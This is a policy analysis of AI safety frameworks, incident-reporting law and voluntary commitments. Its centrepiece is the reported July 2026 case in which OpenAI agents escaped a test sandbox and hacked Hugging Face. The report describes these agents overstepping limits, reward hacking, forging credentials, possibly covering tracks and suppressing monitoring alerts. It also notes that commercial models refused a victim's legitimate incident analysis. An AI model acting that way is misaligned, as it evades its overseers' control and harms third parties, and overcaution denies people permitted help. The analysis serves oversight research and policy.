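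At least one outsider had read the table the same way as the Midas Project before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, with the qualifier "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, was more certain, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

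If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but conceded in the system card that this monitoring was asynchronous and could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal case that internal use was safe. Its defence therefore depended on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

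The evidence on that point is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Its system card described the model's results in simulated attacks as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. However, the newer model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of complex, multi-stage attacks.

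OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. On autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to go without the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to put the safeguards in place or delay the model's wide internal use.

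Only the attorney general can bring a case for such a violation. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is a normal answer from a prosecutor, but it leaves other developers unsure whether a company can rely on what it meant to promise when its published words suggest something else.

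### The promise to halt development

The dispute reopened in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model behind the intrusion clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so the safeguards seemed to be required even under the company's own interpretation. The intrusion does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier.

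The intrusion also drew attention to OpenAI's stronger promise for the Critical level, which is above High in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

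Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to meet the definition. Johnston acknowledged that the definition was vague, since "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the models had exploited. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, but said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra remained paused until they could meet stricter security requirements, while others continued under those requirements.

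On a strict reading, OpenAI did not keep its promise, because development of Astra did not stop completely. However, the promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company could reply that its new requirements were those safeguards. Because the framework left OpenAI to judge whether they were adequate, an outsider would have a hard time proving a breach.

The pause is still some evidence that safety frameworks can change what a developer does. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The 7 August decision about Astra directly triggered an extra monitoring requirement. But the Hugging Face intrusion prompted much of the rest, and OpenAI might have done the same without a framework. The company also announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.

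By then, the promise to halt may no longer have been part of the plan that California enforces. About three months after the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law. Nolan had described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under California law in February, but in July she described the document as voluntary.

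The new framework describes its top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the old Critical level, but the consequences of reaching it differ. OpenAI does not have to stop automatically. Under the new framework's mitigation rules, it can approve further development, internal use or release if it judges the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general might still argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be harder to prove than a failure to follow the official framework.

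### How much the frameworks promise

California enforces whatever a developer has written, so the law can only be as strong as the frameworks. Stelling and her co-authors wrote their assessment at SaferAI, one of the groups that later pressed the European Commission to use its powers. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

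Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
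| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. It is probably also the easiest gap to close, because companies can copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for new science. A bank, for example, has an executive in charge of risk. The median score for having such an executive was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

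Other gaps are harder to close. Most companies made almost no commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet listed. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies say they "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, and that several measure their risks relative to those of competitors. If every company measured risk this way, all of them could lower their standards together while each remained no worse than the rest.

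A company with a low score is not necessarily careless. SaferAI's researchers scored companies' documents, not their internal practices, and gave credit for making a commitment without judging its quality. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the benchmark they used. AI companies have had far less time to develop their practices than airlines, and several have revised their frameworks since the scoring. But a regulator cannot enforce good practices that a company has not written down, so the scores are a fair guide to how much SB 53 can hold companies to.

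### How the promises change

Developers revise their frameworks, so a score describes only the version that was assessed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how much a reader could learn about these revisions from what the companies published about them. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, and he compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in detail.

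Zhu traced each commitment from the old version to the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. He also looked for new commitments. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, when, or how firmly the company committed itself. Changing "will" to "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength was not. He then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked whether someone who read only that account would know that a given commitment had changed and in which direction.

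In the eight pairs for which the company had published an account of the changes, Zhu found 392 material changes, and the account failed to identify 252 of them (64%) properly. For 134 of those, the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but didn't explain what had happened to it. For the other 118, or 30% of all the changes, it gave no indication of the change. xAI published no account for any of the four revisions that Zhu examined.

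Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across the twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies also added 173 commitments. Companies' accounts of the changes failed to properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. This gap comes almost entirely from partial mentions, because companies left out weakened and strengthened commitments completely at about the same rate. There is little sign that they systematically hid weakened commitments, but they did describe them less clearly.

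Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog. xAI had promised to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on one test. It replaced the figure with a general criterion of acceptable risk.

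Promises to stop have weakened too. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under the second, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training in some circumstances until security was good enough. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to delaying development only while it has a significant lead over competitors. Meta changed its rule for models with a "high" risk from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

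Anthropic explained the change in version 3.0 at length, and Meta stated its change plainly in its changelog. Openness about a revision lets outsiders criticise it, but the promise is still weaker. Anthropic wanted commitments it could realistically keep alone, and left the rest for the whole industry to address. That reasoning is also a problem for any law that relies on voluntary promises, because a developer that fears falling behind a less careful rival will hesitate to promise a pause, whether or not the state would enforce it.

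The exact percentages warrant caution. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When other Claude models checked a sample, they often disagreed with his codes on whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, but they agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all. The broad pattern held up in these checks.

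SB 53's requirement to justify material changes has had no visible effect so far on how well companies identify those changes. Companies failed to properly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions they completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five they completed afterward, but the sample is too small to read much into the difference. However, a company can satisfy the requirement by giving general reasons, which don't show readers which promises have changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has gone part of the way by publishing marked-up copies of several revisions, though not of version 3.0, its largest revision.

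### Does the law reward vague promises?

Critics can object that a law like SB 53 punishes the wrong companies. A developer that promises outside testers three weeks can be fined for giving them less, while a competitor that promises to involve outside testers "where appropriate" can skip them almost entirely without being fined. A lawyer who wanted to protect the first company would advise it to make its promises equally vague.

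Some evidence supports this. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had tied a specific safeguard to a specific level of capability. When it released the model, OpenAI had already promised to spell out a narrower meaning in future versions. After the complaint, it put its legal commitments in a separate document designed for baseline requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and Zhu found that its language on revisions follows the California statute almost word for word. A legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to weaken a promise. The company used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, but changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU code require a yearly review.

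But companies were weakening their promises before California could fine them for breaking any. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. If fear of fines were the main cause, that share should have risen. Competition and the difficulty of keeping early promises are at least equally plausible explanations. The law also limits how empty a framework can be, because each framework must cover all ten subjects and the attorney general can sue over one that does not comply.

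The main reply to the objection is that publication lets outsiders compare companies and press them to do better. There is some evidence for this too. The Midas Project built its complaint from public documents within days of the release, without a regulator's help. In response, OpenAI publicly defended its interpretation but did not change the release. SaferAI's scores let an employee, investor or legislator ask why a company has not adopted a practice that a competitor already follows. Companies also lose points for vague language in such assessments. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

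This pressure is limited because outsiders can compare promises much more easily than they can check whether companies keep them. The safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned internal use, and California keeps developers' summaries of the risks from such use confidential. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had been less candid in its system card about the weaknesses of its monitoring, so a company that learns from this might publish less next time.

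I think the objection identifies a real flaw, although the evidence does not yet show that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. The obvious remedy is to set minimum standards for what a framework must contain, so that a company cannot avoid liability by promising less. European rules may already set some of these standards. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its California framework and as the public summary of the one it gives the EU's AI Office, and the EU code requires measurable risk tiers. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the state's attorney general may be able to enforce some commitments that OpenAI made to satisfy the EU.

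## The Hugging Face intrusion and the gaps in incident reporting

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models left the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but OpenAI may not have been legally required to report this one to any of them.

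### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because those safeguards would have hidden the models' full ability, and relied instead on keeping the models off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks got onto the internet, looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

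Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and overestimated how strict OpenAI's grading was. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although this did not raise their scores.

A research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release" model, but a week later OpenAI (2026) explained that it had never meant to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

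| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, and then repairs the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them |
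| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own network, and the company starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead had to do the analysis on its own servers with an open-weight model,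 which anyone can download and run.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says its own alert revealed the intrusion on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents were inside another company's servers.

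OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. It acknowledges that the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes an August talk by two OpenAI employees at Black Hat, a security conference. Some agents had recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but the system monitoring that reasoning did not flag it. Küsters points out that such a signal is easy to find afterwards in a single transcript but very hard to pick out among millions at the time. Missed signs matter for reporting rules because a company can't report what it has not noticed.

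### Similar incidents

The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, it revealed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to the state's complaint. Anthropic found that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

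In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. By 9 October, Punto Informatico reports, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission had added Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testing organisations to the list.

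OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions against reading the figure as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

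### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send the office reports, so a victim or an advocacy group need not wait for the developer. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition:

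1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and it has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

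The first three categories all require actual harm. For the second, the harm has to come from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high bar. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known losses were small. "Loss of control" describes the incident well, but a developer has to report that under the third category only if the model injures someone.

That leaves the fourth, whose elements Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared with what was public in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, they found room for doubt about every one.

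The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires deception, and getting around a control does not necessarily deceive anyone. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence of deception is stronger but mixed. OpenAI's August account says the agents forged administrator credentials inside its network, and TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that they tried to cover their tracks. But Küsters concluded from the Black Hat talk that concealment was not the main problem. A court could probably find deception in some of what the agents did, even if most of the break-in involved none.

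The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception to escape the developer's controls. The agents were taking part in an evaluation throughout, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion.

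They think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk, and an incident with no injuries and limited losses is far from mass casualties. But the element concerns risk, so the amount of harm in this incident can't settle whether it is met. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and both happened here on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and would struggle to argue in court that it showed no material increase in risk.

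KQED reported more definitely that the law did not require a report. It said the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This omits the fourth category and overstates the exclusion. Arnold and Llerena's view that the duty to report is uncertain fits the law's text better, and the facts that have come out since July somewhat strengthen the case for a duty.

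If the duty did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, its report was due by 3 August. The report could have been very short, because the law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. OpenAI's public post of 21 July contained much more than that, so the public probably lost little from the gap in this case, but it would lose much more if another company chose to publish nothing.

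The definition is also hard to apply, because a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it must report. Answering those questions often requires an investigation, so a company with good lawyers can honestly remain unsure for a long time about whether it has to report.

### Did the AI Act?

European rules have a different gap. Under the EU code of practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt, and OpenAI's five-day deadline would have been 25 July. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters adds that Article 55(1)(c), which sets out the duty to report serious incidents, applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

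California's law covers unreleased models, but in most cases it requires a report only if someone is hurt. The European rules also cover break-ins that injure no one, but they may not apply to unreleased models. If an unreleased model hacked a company without injuring anyone, its developer might not have to report the incident under either set of rules.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

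One can reasonably argue that a model loses the exemption once it is inside another company's servers. The exemption lets developers experiment without a regulator supervising every trial, and such a model is no longer part of a trial that the developer controls. But losing the exemption would not by itself put the model on the market. Companies normally do that by supplying a model to others, and OpenAI never supplied its research model to anyone. A court might therefore accept that the Act applies and still find that Article 55 imposes no duty for that model.

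The Commission would have a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the public version has, the model was no longer a secret prototype when the company disclosed the incident. But a case based on GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out the model that did most of the damage.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The officials who pursued OpenAI in the United States relied mostly on older laws. Fifteen state attorneys general argued in a letter to the company that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists their demands that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. None of the fifteen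 represents California, New York or Illinois, so they could not have used those states' definition of a critical safety incident.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a separate formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

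The state was not satisfied with OpenAI's response, which its complaint describes as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had also left detailed questions about other incidents unanswered. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

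On 16 November Bonta filed a suit with two claims in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls. According to TRT Haber, no other US state had brought a case of this kind.

One claim is unfair competition. California law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about the safety of its testing. The company had described secure test environments and robust monitoring, but the complaint alleges that it broke its internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in October, that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable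 monitoring.

The other claim is public nuisance, which means conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing. It does not have to show that OpenAI wanted the attack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

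OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its detailed technical report, independent reports and stronger safeguards. He told CBS News that the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Other developers have had similar incidents. That helps OpenAI if the question is why the state sued only one company, but it does little to answer the claim that the attack was foreseeable, since a danger that every lab has recognised is, if anything, easier to foresee. OpenAI's voluntary work since July is a better argument, especially against a court order, though much of it came too late to affect whether the earlier testing was reasonable.

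A coalition of online safety and consumer groups had already sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to stop them from developing their models further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The coalition wants far more than Bonta, who is asking for safer testing. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the state's suit as confirmation of what his group had long warned about.

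In October the EU's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. Such a case would not depend on whether the companies should have filed an incident report.

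### Why California relied on general law

The front page of the complaint cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance law, but neither it nor the introduction cites SB 53. Press accounts describe only those two claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, and a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. The allegations that OpenAI broke its own policies and misdescribed its safeguards also come close to what SB 53 prohibits.

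Bonta's office has not explained the choice, but several reasons are likely. The reporting duty in SB 53 is uncertain, and a suit based on it could fail over the meaning of "deceptive techniques". SB 53's penalty for broken promises may not help much either, because it applies to the less demanding of OpenAI's two frameworks. A broken promise in another policy would be easier to use in a claim about misleading the public.

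The remedies also differ. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the general laws, he is seeking much smaller fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but he can also ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably still matter more.

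The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, would be a poor substitute because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to do so. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably be a crime under the act.

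Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the lawsuit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Myrow added that this depends on the parties not settling before trial. The state is therefore suing partly to get information it would have received in the summer under a good reporting law.

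Litigation is an expensive way to find out. California's complaint, like the Midas Project's, draws on OpenAI's disclosures, so it may also discourage candour. The state was entitled to use them, and a company should not be able to avoid liability by publishing a blog post. But Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. Mandatory reporting would reduce that disadvantage, because careful and secretive companies alike would have to report the same facts to the state.

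General law also gives developers little guidance in advance. A judge can decide in 2027 or later that OpenAI's testing in July 2026 was unreasonable, but a smaller developer won't learn from that ruling how strong its own test environment has to be. No court has yet ruled on either of California's claims.

### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena think model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when no one has been hurt. They would also drop the requirement to prove deception or loss of control, and ask instead whether the government would learn something new about the risks from an event. Unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures could all qualify. They argue that a wider duty would be easy to meet, since the current laws require little more than a date and a summary. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for incidents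 that call for a longer report.

It is hard to decide which incidents developers should have to report. METR found that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, the Office of Emergency Services would receive a flood of reports about models looking for shortcuts. If they had to report only shocking incidents, the office would learn little that wasn't already in the news. One workable rule would require a report whenever a model gains access to another organisation's systems without permission. That would have covered Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the three organisations that Claude attacked, and a developer could apply it without deciding whether its model had meant to deceive anyone. It wouldn't cover a model that took over its developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents also did, so the law would need a second rule for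 that.

Incident reporting rules need to cover unreleased models explicitly, especially in Europe. Developers usually use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and the most dangerous tests happen then. Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports on these models in addition to incident reports. Regular reports do not depend on a release date, so they would not tempt a company to rush its assessment before a launch. Küsters suggests that the Commission could use the code of practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how to report incidents from pre-release tests. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but it could not override the exemption in Article 2(8) if a court read that exemption literally.

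A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them, much as a duty to fix them can. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only when a risk assessment finds a problem. If the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company can do fewer or worse ones. The same goes for monitoring. OpenAI's agents were active for weeks before their activity caused an outage, and a company with even weaker monitoring might never have had anything to report. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements alongside the reporting duty. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage.

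A third proposal is to give an agency rulemaking power, so that it could adjust the categories without a new statute. The legislature wrote the fourth category before anything like the Hugging Face intrusion had happened, and it will probably guess wrong about the next unexpected incident too. An agency could add a new kind of incident within months and drop one that had become well understood. Developers may reasonably worry that the agency would only add categories, which is a reason to give it a narrow mandate, as Arnold and Llerena propose. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the intrusion that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished.

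Agencies would also need the power to investigate, because the important questions often become clear only after an incident. In July, outsiders wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating, how long OpenAI had taken to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A form written in advance could not have covered all of that. Developers also need not supply all of this information while engineers are still containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first and a full report once the incident is over.

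OpenAI eventually answered many of these questions. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. But OpenAI had arranged that investigation itself, and another company could choose not to. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. No agency in California or the EU yet does the same for AI, and the AI Office would need a clearer mandate and more staff to do so.

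## Voluntary commitments to the White House

After the Hugging Face intrusion and several similar incidents, the Trump administration turned to voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a short accord at the White House on how they would control their models. The Biden administration had taken much the same approach in 2023, and researchers have since measured how well companies kept those earlier promises.

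### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described.

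| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Work on risks to society, including privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
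| Apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change, and educate workers and citizens | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The top score in the table is partly an artifact of the scoring method. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they received full scores for the promise to mark such content. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

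Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 23% in their table of results. The difference comes from Palantir. They list it among the eleven companies with no points but give it full marks in the table.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and describing their security in detail may help a thief. But a company has to publicize its rewards for outsiders who find flaws, or they won't attract reports. Half of the companies still scored zero there, so at least some of the low scores probably reflect broken promises.

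Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. Companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, without explaining how. The researchers gave a point to any company that named such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of them, often because the commitments were so vague.

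The companies could exploit the same vagueness. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists the steps it has taken on each commitment.

It is harder to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps market them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mostly show that a company promised what it was already doing.

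### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on safety frameworks and cover risk management, accountability and transparency. The group was more international than the one in Washington and included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

SaferAI gave companies' frameworks a median score of 18%, which is a rough measure of how much substance the promises made in Seoul produced. It is rough because SaferAI used its own criteria rather than the Seoul text, and a company could keep its promise to write a framework and still score badly. California has since required large developers to write such a document, so a voluntary pledge can at least prepare the way for a law.

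### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

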